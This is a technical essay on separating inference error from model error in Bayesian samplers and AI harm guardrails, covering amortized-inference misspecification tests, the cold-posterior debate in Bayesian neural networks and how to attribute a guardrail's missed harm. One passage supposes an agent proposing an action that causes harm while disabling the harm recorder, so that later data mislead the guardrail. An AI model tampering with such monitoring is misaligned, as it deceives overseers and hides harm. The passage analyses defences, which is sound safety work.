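The test that Schmitt and colleagues designed for amortized samplers uses summaries of the data. Many such samplers have a summary network, which condenses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and an inference network, which turns that list into a posterior. In an earlier version of the paper, from November 2022, they explain that raw datasets would be harder to compare because they are often large and vary in length.

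During training, they add a penalty that pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard normal distribution. They then compare the summaries of real datasets with the simulated ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity of two real summaries + average similarity of two simulated summaries − 2 × average similarity of a real and a simulated summary

The similarity is high when two summaries are close together and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the real and simulated summaries have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. They do not cancel exactly in finite samples, so Schmitt and colleagues repeat the calculation with simulated datasets in place of the real ones. If the MMD for the real datasets is above the 95th percentile of the MMDs for the simulated ones, the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

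A guardrail will often have only one log to test. The first term is then constant, because it compares the log's summary with itself, and the second term doesn't depend on the log. The test therefore measures only how close the log's summary is to the simulated ones.

Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on five problems.

| Problem | How the test data differed from the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
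| Two unknown means | Different prior, different noise level or contaminated readings | With two summary numbers, only the prior errors were detectable; with four, all were |
| Cancer cells | Dead tissue that the model left out | Nearly always detected at a 75% rate of cell death |
| Decision times | Some unusually fast or slow responses | MMD rose with the share of such responses |
| COVID-19 in Germany | One part of the epidemic model removed | Detected in 63% to 99.8% of cases from one time series, and nearly always from five |
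| Handwritten digits | Digits and styles absent from training | MMD rose sharply for new digits |

The test missed errors in the first problem because two numbers are enough to infer two means. The summary network can discard everything else, including the spread of the readings, so a test on those summaries cannot detect the wrong noise level. Adding two more numbers let the test detect the error, but it also made the network's estimates of the means less accurate when the model was wrong. With only two numbers, those estimates were hardly affected. However, the comparison used only the posterior means. If the real noise is greater than the model assumes, a posterior with the right mean will still be too narrow.

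The COVID-19 test shows that a pass with one dataset is weak evidence that a model is well specified. Schmitt and colleagues ran the test on real German case numbers from 1 March to 21 April 2020, found no discrepancy, and concluded that the model was well specified for that period. But in their simulations with one time series, the test failed to detect the removal of the group of disease carriers 37% of the time, and the removal of the part that describes how cases are reported 21% of the time. The real data could therefore have passed even if the model had an error as large as either of these.

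A larger MMD does not always mean a larger error in the posterior, although they also describe the MMD as a reliable proxy for how far to trust it. In one version of the digits experiment, unusual handwriting styles gave an MMD of 0.165 and an error of 0.896 in the inferred style. The unseen digit 9 gave an MMD of 2.470, about 15 times as high, but a smaller error of 0.693.

### Newer tests

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) checks for model error by using a network to predict the full dataset from its summary. If the real dataset is too far from the prediction, the method adjusts the summary before inferring the posterior. The comparison could reveal faults that the summary leaves out. Designers can set the false alarm rate using simulated data, but in the paper's experiments the test missed contamination too small to cross the threshold.

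*Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2025) runs many tests, each for a particular distortion of the simulator. The paper demonstrates this on GW150914, the first directly detected gravitational wave. For a plant, the designers could list distortions such as a drifting sensor or a missing reading. A failed test would suggest what to repair, although the method may miss distortions that nobody listed.

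*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) compares the posteriors of several separately trained networks on the same real data. Networks that agree on simulated data may extrapolate differently when the real data are unusual, so strong disagreement is a sign of possible model error. Poor training can also cause disagreement, so the paper compares the disagreement with a reference value. Agreement is weaker evidence against model error, since networks trained on the same simulations may all miss the same hypothesis.

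### Why a wrong model produces a wrong network

The disagreement between networks is inference error, but model error can cause it. Networks are trained to be accurate on average over simulated datasets, so data that the model rarely produces has little influence on training. When no hypothesis in the model can produce the observed summaries, the network must extrapolate. According to *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026), this often leads to overconfident or misleading posteriors.

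In the valve example, suppose the designers give C a prior of 0.00001 instead of 0.01. With exact inference, three suspicious logs are enough to recover from this mistake, because they raise the estimated harm to about 0.40. But a network has to learn that answer from simulations. In a million simulated sets of three logs, only about three will show the suspicious pattern in every log, compared with about 1,250 under the correct prior.

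The network might therefore have only three examples showing that the valve is dangerous. If it underestimates the harm and the guardrail allows the action, the miss is inference error, because a guardrail using exact inference with the same bad prior would have blocked the action. But the network had so few examples because the prior was bad.

Schmitt and colleagues measured this effect in their decision-time experiment. They trained a network on a model of how people choose between two options, then replaced 10% of the responses with unusually fast ones, unusually slow ones, or a mixture of both. They also fitted the same model to the same data using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The model was wrong for both methods, so any difference between their results came from inference.

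| Test data | Difference between network and Markov chains | MMD of the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast responses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The difference was more than ten times as large with fast responses as with clean data. It also increased in the same order as the MMD, so in this experiment the test for model error gave a useful warning of inference error.

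Even a prior that covers the real data can be too broad. Schmitt and colleagues point out that if realistic datasets make up only a small part of the simulations, a network with a limited training budget may learn them badly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* notes that more accurate simulators tend to be slower, so reducing model error may leave designers with fewer simulations and a poorly trained network.

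### A participant in the tail of the prior

Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, found the same problem in real data. Their model describes people who switch between guessing quickly and deciding carefully. They trained a network on it, and simulation-based calibration (SBC) on 1,000 simulated datasets showed no miscalibration. They then applied the network to data from 11 participants and computed reference posteriors with Markov chains.

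The last column of the table gives a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the network's draws from those of the Markov chains. Guessing would give 50%.

| Participant | MMD p-value | Pareto k | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025 | 3.81 | 99% |
| G | 0.072 | 1.61 | 98% |
| K | 0.060 | 0.76 | 82% |
| B | 0.084 | 0.49 | 62% |
| D | 0.168 | 0.41 | 71% |
| C | 0.664 | 0.46 | 56% |

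For participant A, the Markov chains placed two parameters of the guessing state in the tails of the prior. The network had trained on few datasets with such values and greatly underestimated both parameters. SBC had not revealed this because it draws its test cases from the same prior, so its tests rarely included values like A's.

Kucharský and Bürkner used a 10% level for the MMD test, which flagged participants A, B, G and K. With 11 participants, about one false alarm is likely at that level even if the model is right. At the more common 5% level, the test would have flagged only A, although the network's posterior for G was almost as bad as its posterior for A. D passed both the MMD test and the Pareto k test, but the classifier could still distinguish D's two sets of draws fairly well.

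Reweighting could correct the draws for B but not those for A or G, which need Markov chains like those in Li and colleagues' correction steps. Running all 11 datasets took about 15 minutes with Markov chains and 40 seconds with the network, so rerunning the doubtful ones with Markov chains would have taken little time.

The error for A also had little effect on the estimated probability that A was guessing on each trial. The network and the Markov chains gave nearly identical probabilities because the two states were easy to tell apart. A guardrail whose harm estimate depended only on the state would have made almost the same decision with either method. The designers should therefore compare harm estimates as well as posteriors before they conclude that an inference error caused a miss.

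### Calibration with a mismatched simulator

SBC normally uses the same model for simulation and inference. If the data are deliberately simulated from a different model, the ranks show how much the difference matters. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (Martin and Mortlock, 2025) uses this as a heuristic measure of robustness.

One study compared two models for fitting a straight line to noisy data. The first assumed normal distributions throughout, while the second described the scatter around the line with Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values. Across 400 simulated datasets containing outliers, the normal model gave biased estimates of the slope and intercept, but the t-distribution model did not. Both models overestimated the scatter, the t-distribution model by less. The pattern was the same when the measurement errors came from distributions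 with heavier tails than either model assumed for them.

The designers of a guardrail could use simulations to test it against model errors they consider plausible. For example, they might simulate crossed wires with a probability of 0.01 while the guardrail uses a prior of 0.00001, or simulate noisier sensors than the likelihood assumes. If the true hypothesis tends to be more dangerous than the sampler's draws, the guardrail is vulnerable to that error.

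The ranks still cannot separate model error from inference error. Suppose the simulator includes C, the guardrail's model leaves it out, and inference is exact. If the test quantity only records whether a hypothesis is C, the ranks have the same distribution as in ordinary SBC with a correct model and a sampler that always drops C. For a trained network, a mismatched simulator can cause both errors at once. Running Markov chains on some of the same datasets would show how much of the failure remains when inference is accurate.

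This method measures the effect of errors the designers have thought of. It does not show whether the real plant has any of them.

### Hypotheses that fit equally well

A simulator may reproduce the data and still give biased estimates of the quantity of interest, as Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) note in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*. For example, suppose a pressure gauge always reads 0.5 too high and the model omits this offset. A pressure estimate 0.5 above the true value then explains the readings perfectly, and with a broad prior, neither a prior nor a posterior predictive check will detect the error.

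Ruhlmann and colleagues correct such errors with a small set of real cases where they know both the data and the true parameters. At the plant, engineers could compare the gauge with a more accurate one, or open some valves and inspect the wiring. This works only if someone can determine the true parameters independently, which may be impossible for a harm that has never happened.

Bengio and colleagues describe an extreme case with two hypotheses, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. As long as the recorder works, any statistic that the designers compute from past data has the same distribution under both, so every predictive check gives them the same p-value.

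Suppose the agent proposes an action that would cause harm and also disable the recorder, and suppose the actual-harm hypothesis is true. That hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.90, and the recorded-harm hypothesis gives 0.01. The guardrail's limit is 0.10. If the actual-harm hypothesis has a prior of 0.20 and the recorded-harm hypothesis has the rest, the average rule gives 0.188 and the guardrail blocks the action. If the actual-harm prior is 0.05, the rule gives about 0.055 and the guardrail allows the action. The decision depends on whether that prior is above about 0.10, and no amount of data from a working recorder can change the decision.

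If the recorder fails, the data become misleading. Suppose someone takes this action by accident, harm occurs, and the recorder registers none. A record of no harm had a probability of only 0.10 under the actual-harm hypothesis and 0.99 under the recorded-harm hypothesis, so Bayes' rule lowers the probability of actual harm from 0.20 to about 0.025. The next time the agent proposes the action, the average rule estimates the harm at 0.032 and the guardrail admits the action. A predictive check would also favour the recorded-harm hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicted the false record.

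The cautious rule can help here. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, its list is very likely to contain both hypotheses until the recorder fails. If the actual-harm hypothesis counts tampering with the recorder as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. In the example, an α of 0.01 keeps both hypotheses on the list with either prior, so the rule uses a harm probability of 0.90. This works only if the designers include the actual-harm hypothesis and give it enough prior probability, and the sampler finds it.

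## The dispute over cold posteriors in Bayesian neural networks

Researchers have spent years trying to decide whether poor predictions from Bayesian neural networks came from the sampler or the model. In these networks, a hypothesis is one setting of all the network's weights, which can number in the millions. The network predicts by averaging over settings drawn from an approximate posterior, much as a guardrail averages harm probabilities. The researchers first ran diagnostics on the sampler, which ruled out some possible causes. They then compared it with a sampler that needed far more computation, and tested the remaining causes by changing parts of the model.

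### Cooling a posterior

A cold posterior is a posterior that someone has deliberately sharpened. Its formula uses a temperature T below 1:

cold posterior(h) = score(h)^(1/T) / (sum of score^(1/T) over all hypotheses)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures move probability towards the hypotheses with the highest scores. In the valve example, a temperature of 0.5 squares every score, which reduces the posterior probability of C from 0.316 to 0.229 and the estimated harm from 0.296 to 0.215. At a temperature of 0.1, A has more than 99% of the probability and the estimated harm is 0.012.

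A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to counting all the data twice and squaring the prior, so cooling overstates the evidence. If the data come from the model, the exact posterior gives the best predictions on average, so cooling makes them worse. When cooling improves predictions, the prior, the likelihood or the inference is probably at fault, but the improvement alone does not show which.

### The case for the sampler's innocence

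Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) began the dispute with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They studied ResNet-20, which sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a CNN-LSTM, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. At a temperature of 1, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. ResNet-20 did much better at temperatures below 0.1, and the CNN-LSTM did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

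The experiments that reported the cold posterior effect used stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) but needs less computation. It calculates each step from a small batch of the training data and omits the step that accepts or rejects each move. Both shortcuts can introduce sampling error, so the sampler was an obvious possible explanation for the effect.

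| Suspect | Test | Conclusion in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate simulation of the chain | Temperature diagnostics | Ruled out with fairly high confidence |
| No accept-or-reject step | Comparison with HMC on small networks | Ruled out |
| Noise from small batches | Batches of different sizes | Not enough to explain the effect |
| Too few draws | Extrapolation to unlimited draws | Ruled out |
| Training techniques that distort the likelihood | ResNet-20 without them | Unlikely, but the test was slightly inconclusive |
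| Bad prior | Draws from the prior, and changes to its variance | Probably involved |

The temperature diagnostics work because this sampler moves through the space of weights like a particle with a position and a momentum. The kinetic temperature is computed from the momenta, whose correct distribution is known. If the simulation is accurate, about 99% of the network's variables (such as the weights of one layer) should have a kinetic temperature inside the 99% range implied by that distribution.

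The configurational temperature is calculated from the positions by multiplying each weight by the slope of −log(score) at that point and averaging over the weights. Its expected value is T. For example, if a weight has a standard normal posterior, the slope equals the weight, so the product is the weight squared, which averages 1.

Wenzel and colleagues improved the sampler by adjusting the step size for each layer and shrinking the steps in repeated cycles. The table shows results at a temperature of 1.

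| Network | Improvements | Variables in kinetic range (target 99%) | Configurational temperature (target 1) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Both | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
| ResNet-20 | Neither | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | Both | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% |
| CNN-LSTM | Neither | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% |

Without the improvements, the CNN-LSTM did no better than chance. Its configurational temperature was still almost perfect, and only its kinetic temperature showed the problem.

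Neither diagnostic can detect a missed mode. Suppose the posterior of a weight consists of two equal normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −10 and 10, and the sampler never leaves the one at 10, so it misses half of the posterior. Near 10, the slope is the weight minus 10, and the product of the slope and the weight still averages 1. The momenta have the same distribution in either mode. The sampler therefore passes both checks.

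The comparison with HMC used networks with one to three layers of ten units each. Wenzel and colleagues generated the data from the prior and the model, so a temperature of 1 had to be best on average, and any cold posterior effect would have come from the sampler. Both samplers performed best at a temperature of 1. This was good evidence that the missing accept-or-reject step did not cause the effect, but only for networks much smaller than ResNet-20.

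### Suspicion falls on the prior

Because the sampler did not seem to be at fault, Wenzel and colleagues examined the prior, which gave every weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a prior predictive check, they repeatedly drew weights for ResNet-20 from this prior and ran the network on the training images with each draw. A typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

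Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect. In a separate experiment, deeper and wider networks needed lower temperatures. This suggested a connection with the prior, because a prior over more weights can have more influence.

Wenzel and colleagues tested the likelihood less thoroughly. They had trained ResNet-20 with data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the images, and batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Neither fits the usual definition of a likelihood. When they removed both, accuracy was 87.8% at a temperature of about 0.02 and 87.1% at a temperature of 1, and cross-entropy was practically the same. They concluded that the likelihood probably did not explain the cold posterior effect, partly because the CNN-LSTM had shown the effect without either technique.

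### An expensive reference

A year later, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) interpreted the same ResNet-20 result differently. They considered the predictions at a temperature of 1 nearly optimal once augmentation and batch normalisation were removed. They also built a much better reference sampler by running HMC on the whole training set at every step and including the accept-or-reject correction.

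The CIFAR-10 experiment used three HMC chains, run on 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each draw took 70,248 steps and about an hour. Discarding the first 50 draws of each chain left 720 in total. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for the ordinary network. At a temperature of 1, the HMC predictions were more accurate than those of the ordinary network or of 50 such networks combined.

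Izmailov and colleagues did not use data augmentation with HMC, because it makes the score random and has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. To test whether augmentation had caused the earlier result, they ran the sampler and code of Wenzel and colleagues with and without augmentation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | On | 87.5% | 91.1% |
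| Filter response | On | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | Off | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | Off | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Filter response normalisation processes each image separately, so it avoids one of the problems with the likelihood. With either kind of normalisation, cooling helped when data augmentation was on and hurt when it was off. Izmailov and colleagues therefore described the cold posterior effect as largely an artifact of augmentation.

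The study reached this conclusion by changing the model while keeping the old sampler. It left HMC with augmentation to future work, so its HMC reference did not measure the sampler's error in the setting where ResNet-20 had shown the cold posterior effect. Augmentation also adds noise to every sampling step, so turning it off may have improved the inference as well as the likelihood.

The HMC reference did show that the old sampler was imperfect without augmentation. The sampler's most probable class matched HMC's on 91.0% of test images, while one HMC chain matched the other two on 94.0%. The average total variation distance between predicted class probabilities was 0.111 between the old sampler and HMC, and 0.074 between HMC chains. Passing the temperature diagnostics therefore did not guarantee accurate predictions, although Izmailov and colleagues did not report those diagnostics for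 these runs.

The CNN-LSTM was trained without augmentation, so augmentation can't explain its poor result. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on it at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and accuracy was highest at a temperature of 1. But their prior had a variance at least 40 times smaller than the original experiment's, so the two experiments differed in both sampler and prior. They also reran the original code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at a temperature of 1, compared with 81% in the original paper. The settings may explain some of the poor result, but Izmailov and colleagues did not identify which ones were responsible.

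More accurate inference did not always improve predictions. HMC classified 70.9% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a less exact sampler that needed less compute classified 78.8% correctly. On a smaller network that classified handwritten digits, running HMC at a lower temperature made it much more robust to noise. A sampler can therefore predict better because it approximates the posterior less accurately. A cold posterior effect that is absent on ordinary test data can also still appear on unusual data.

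### Whether the reference had converged

Earlier work gave reasons to doubt that any Markov chain could sample these posteriors properly. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) found that such chains generally fail to converge to the posterior over the weights but can still give accurate predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues checked their HMC runs with R-hat, a statistic that compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within each. A value near 1 means the chains agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most individual weights but very high for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions of weights.

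Differences in weights between chains do not always affect predictions. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. The chains agreed on most of the outputs, which is more relevant evidence about predictions.

However, chains can also agree because they all missed the same mode. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that undiscovered regions could, in theory, contain most of the posterior mass. They found no evidence of this in the predictions but could not rule it out. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also warns that exploring a posterior with so many dimensions can take an impractical amount of computation.

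### Changing one part of the model at a time

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, argued against concluding from the HMC results that the old sampler had caused the effect. Turning off augmentation removed the effect even with that sampler. Either the sampler was accurate enough in this setting, or the effect did not require inaccurate inference.

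They also cited stronger evidence from Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) found that cooling can help in this setting when the model overestimates the noise in the data. For example, suppose a gauge has noise of variance 1 but the model assumes 4, and the prior is very broad. A temperature of 0.25 raises the likelihood to the fourth power, which divides its variance by four and corrects the mistake. Because inference is exact throughout, the improvement comes entirely from correcting model error.

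Noci and colleagues then tested three possible causes with the kind of sampler Wenzel and colleagues had used. The first was how people select images for a dataset. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) had proposed that if a dataset includes an image only when several people independently agree on its label, the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power of the number of labellers, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood.

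CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, both went through such selection, but without data augmentation a temperature of 1 was close to optimal on both. Noci and colleagues then simulated much stricter selection by having copies of a trained network label the images and keeping only those on which all the copies agreed. The cold posterior effect appeared when they selected both the training and test images this way, but not when they selected only the training images.

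In the second test, they turned augmentation back on, and the effect appeared on both datasets. In the third, they left augmentation off and trained ResNet-20 on random subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images. The log-likelihood grows with the number of images while the log-prior stays the same, so a bad prior should do more damage on smaller subsets. The effect was stronger on the smaller subsets, although the full dataset had shown none. If selection had been the cause, the best temperature should not have depended on the size of the subset.

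Noci and colleagues took this as a strong indication that the prior was at fault. They used the same total number of sampling updates for every subset, so shorter runs could not explain the result. But a smaller dataset also changes the shape of the posterior, and possibly how hard it is to sample. Noci and colleagues acknowledged that their inference might be inaccurate even though it passed the temperature diagnostics. They also noted that the problem with augmentation could lie in the prior, because augmentation expresses the belief that flipped or shifted images belong to the same class.

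They concluded that selection, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, so a real case is unlikely to have a single cause.

### The dispute since 2021

Later work confirmed that augmentation matters but disagreed about how much it explains. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models with a proper likelihood for augmented data and still found the effect. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) used theory and experiments to argue that cooling the likelihood is enough to correct the error ordinary augmentation introduces. These results are compatible if augmentation is one of several causes.

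In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) designed a prior that favours confident predictions. With this prior, the posterior at a temperature of 1 performed nearly as well as a cold posterior. The result leaves open whether the original prior was at fault, because a new prior can also compensate for a likelihood that assumes too many wrong labels. Widening the normal prior made draws from the prior more confident but had almost no effect on the posterior's confidence. A prior predictive check can therefore be a poor guide to how a change in the prior will affect the posterior.

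Other researchers have tried to describe what the different causes have in common. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, argues that the effect implies both model error and underfitting, in which the ordinary posterior fits the training data too loosely. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) disputes the narrower claim that cooling only corrects the assumed amount of noise, and points out that Bayesian inference alone does not guarantee good performance on new data.

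The effect has since appeared outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it in reinforcement learning, where lower temperatures were clearly associated with better performance on a set of simple video games. According to *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the effect still raises questions about both the prior and the inference.

Inference error also remains a plausible cause of the cold posterior effect for some methods. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) concerns an approximation that treats a network's weights as independent, which can make its predictions too uncertain. Cooling can then bring the predictions closer to those of the exact posterior, even when the prior and likelihood are correct.

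## Attributing a particular miss

The researchers who studied cold posteriors could rerun their experiments and change one part at a time, but investigators of a harm at the plant have only one log, one decision and one outcome. However, the harm also gives them a specific hypothesis to test, which a search for missed modes lacks. If an engineer opens the sensor and finds crossed wires, they don't have to search through quintillions of hypotheses to think of C.

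To tell inference error from model error, the investigators need to know whether exact inference with the same model would have blocked the action. They can work towards an answer in five steps:

1. Ask whether chance is enough to explain the harm.
2. State the hypothesis that predicted the harm, and check whether the model can express it.
3. Score this hypothesis on the data from before the harm, and compare its score with those of the hypotheses the sampler drew.
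4. Recompute the decision with the hypothesis added, or with a more accurate sampler.
5. If the hypothesis had a low posterior probability, compare its prior and likelihood with those of its rivals.

### Chance

If a guardrail admits actions at an estimated harm probability of 0.017, about one in 60 admitted actions should cause harm. If the estimates are right and the actions are independent, 60 admissions have a 64% chance of producing at least one harm, but only a 2% chance of producing four or more. When the estimates vary, investigators can sum them over all admitted actions to get the expected number of harms.

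An excess of harms shows that the estimates were too low, but the cause could be the sampler, the model or an agent that seeks out actions whose risk is underestimated. An ordinary number of harms doesn't show that every decision was right. The guardrail should have blocked the valve action even if its other 59 estimates were correct.

The investigators can also learn little from the harm alone about which hypothesis was true. If C has a prior of 0.00001, the harm raises its posterior probability from 0.0005 to only 0.023, and a worn valve remains the most probable explanation. The investigators therefore need to inspect the valve and the sensor.

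### A hypothesis the model can express

Suppose the inspection finds crossed wires. The investigators then try to express C in the model's terms, with a prior probability, a probability for any possible log, and a probability that the proposed action causes harm. If the model cannot express C, the prior excludes it and no sampler could have drawn it. In that case, exact inference over A and B gives 0.017, so the miss is model error.

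An engineer's account of an accident is usually less complete than this. "Two leads were swapped" is not enough to determine the probability of the whole log, because it leaves out which leads. Bengio and colleagues expect a full theory of the evidence to be too large for practical calculations, and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. Without such bounds, investigators have to fill in the missing details, for example by averaging the likelihood over every pair of leads that someone could have swapped.

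### An upper bound from the scores

The score must use the prior as it stood before the harm and the log as it stood when the guardrail made its decision. Let s be the score of C, and let S be the total score of the distinct hypotheses among the sampler's draws, none of which is C. Z includes all these scores and possibly others, so

posterior probability of C ≤ s / (S + s)

If the prior of C is 0.00001, the bound is 0.000005 / 0.0110, or about 0.00045. Adding C at that weight would raise the estimated harm by less than 0.001, so missing C does not count as a sampler error under the average rule. If the prior is 0.01 and the sampler never draws C, the bound is 0.0050 / 0.0158, or 0.316.

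C's posterior probability may be low even when the bound is high, because the sampler may have missed other hypotheses that would increase Z. The same ratio is also a lower bound on the total posterior probability of all hypotheses absent from the draws, because that total is 1 − S/Z and Z is at least S + s. In the example, the draws therefore leave out at least 31.6% of the posterior, whether or not all of it belongs to C.

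When thousands of draws contain only A and B, such a large gap is clear evidence of inference error. But if the posterior covers millions of hypotheses of similar probability, even a perfect sampler's draws will miss most of them. The investigators then need to compare how often the sampler draws particular hypotheses.

### The odds test

Dividing one hypothesis's score by another's gives their exact posterior odds, because Z cancels. The odds of C against A are 0.0050 / 0.0090, or 0.56, so a correct sampler draws C about 56 times for every 100 draws of A. A sampler that gives C a probability of 0.01 and A a probability of 0.825 has odds of 0.012, which are 46 times too low regardless of Z or the other hypotheses in the model.

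If the sampler doesn't report probabilities, the investigators can count draws. Among draws that are either A or C, 36% should be C, so a correct sampler would produce ten draws of A before any of C only 1.2% of the time. If the prior were 0.00001, even a correct sampler would return no C in about 63% of runs of 1,000 draws, so the absence of C would not be evidence against the sampler.

*Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) trains networks with fewer simulations by using the fact that an exact sampler's importance weights are all equal. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) adds the variance of the log weights to the training loss, so the network can also learn from real data whose true parameters are unknown.

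They tested this on a model with ten unknown means, each with a prior centred on 0. With ordinary training, the network's posterior became extremely narrow when the observed data were centred on 2 or more. With the added loss, it stayed close to the exact posterior even for data well beyond anything in training.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, when the likelihood is known, only the exact posterior of the stated model minimises this loss, even if the real data don't fit the model. So a failed odds test on the real log is evidence of inference error even if the prior or likelihood is also wrong, as long as the investigators calculate the scores correctly.

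In their experiments, they calculate the variance from the network's own draws, so the loss could stay low if the network never drew C. After an accident, the investigators can add C themselves, but they also need a likelihood that the network did not learn. This is because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, a learned likelihood and a learned posterior can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. For example, if the likelihood is flat and the posterior equals the prior, all the weights are equal.

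### Recomputing the decision

A sampler can be badly wrong without having caused the miss. Suppose the model also includes D, a harmless kind of sensor noise, with a prior of 0.05 taken from A's, a likelihood of 0.80 and a harm probability of 0.01. A sampler that draws neither C nor D leaves out 81% of the posterior. Exact inference gives an estimated harm of 0.092, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.10 would still have opened the valve. But if the investigators add only C to the sampler's draws and normalise the scores, they get 0.306 and wrongly conclude that the sampler caused the miss.

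The investigators should therefore also run a reference sampler, such as parallel tempering or long Markov chains, and start some of the chains at C. The sampler may find hypotheses like D that nobody thought of, but it may also miss some, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the sampler.

The original example has no D, and the results for the three versions are clear. In the second and third versions, the sampler is exact for its own model.

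| | Sampler never draws C | Prior of C is 0.00001 | C absent from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of C | 0.0050 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| Upper bound on its posterior | 0.316 | 0.00045 | 0 |
| Exact odds of C against A | 0.56 | 0.00056 | 0 |
| Sampler's odds | 0 | 0.00056 | 0 |
| Average rule, recomputed | 0.296 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Cautious rule, recomputed (α = 0.0009) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cause of the miss | Inference error | Prior too low, if C is really more common | Hypothesis missing from the prior |

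The cause of a miss can depend on which rule the guardrail uses. If C has a prior of 0.00001 and α is small enough for the cautious rule's guarantee to hold, C stays on the list, and exact inference under that rule blocks the action. If the guardrail instead admitted the action because none of its 1,000 draws was C, the miss is inference error. Under the average rule, exact inference would also have admitted the action, so the same miss would not be due to inference error.

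Two errors can also combine to cause a miss. Suppose the prior gives C half its proper probability, and the sampler gives C a third of the odds that the scores imply. If only the prior is wrong, the estimated harm is 0.18, and if only the sampler is wrong, it is 0.13. The guardrail blocks the action in either case. If both are wrong, the estimate is 0.080, and the guardrail admits the action. Correcting either error would have prevented the harm, so attributing the miss to only one of them would be misleading.

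If the prior probability of C is 0.00001 and the sampler also never draws C, the investigators need to correct both errors. After changing the prior, they should rerun the actual sampler, because exact inference would not reveal that the sampler still never draws C.

### Prior, likelihood and harm probability

When C had a low posterior probability, comparing it with A shows which factor was responsible.

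| Version | Prior odds of C against A | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 to 90 | 50 | 0.56 |
| Prior of C is 0.00001 | 1 to 90,000 | 50 | 0.00056 |
| Likelihood of C is 0.0005 | 1 to 90 | 0.05 | 0.00056 |

The last two versions have the same posterior odds for different reasons. In one, the log is strong evidence for crossed wires, but the prior against them outweighs it. In the other, the log is evidence against crossed wires under the model's likelihood.

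The low probability given to crossed wires may have been correct. Engineers can test the likelihood by crossing the wires on a spare sensor and recording how often it produces similar logs. They can compare the prior with maintenance records. If only one sensor in 100,000 has crossed wires, the prior was right and the plant was unlucky. Finding crossed wires after the accident is some evidence against the low prior, because the model with that prior gives them only a 2.3% probability even after the harm, but one case cannot settle whether the prior was wrong.

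If C had a high posterior probability and the sampler drew it often enough, the remaining possible cause of the miss is an error in the probability of harm under C. Neither the score bound nor the odds test uses that probability.

### The equivalent prior

All these steps require a record of the prior. Without one, the output for a single log cannot show whether the sampler or the prior was wrong. Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, explain why by working backwards from the sampler's output to the prior that would make it exact:

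equivalent prior(h) ∝ q(h) / P(data | h)

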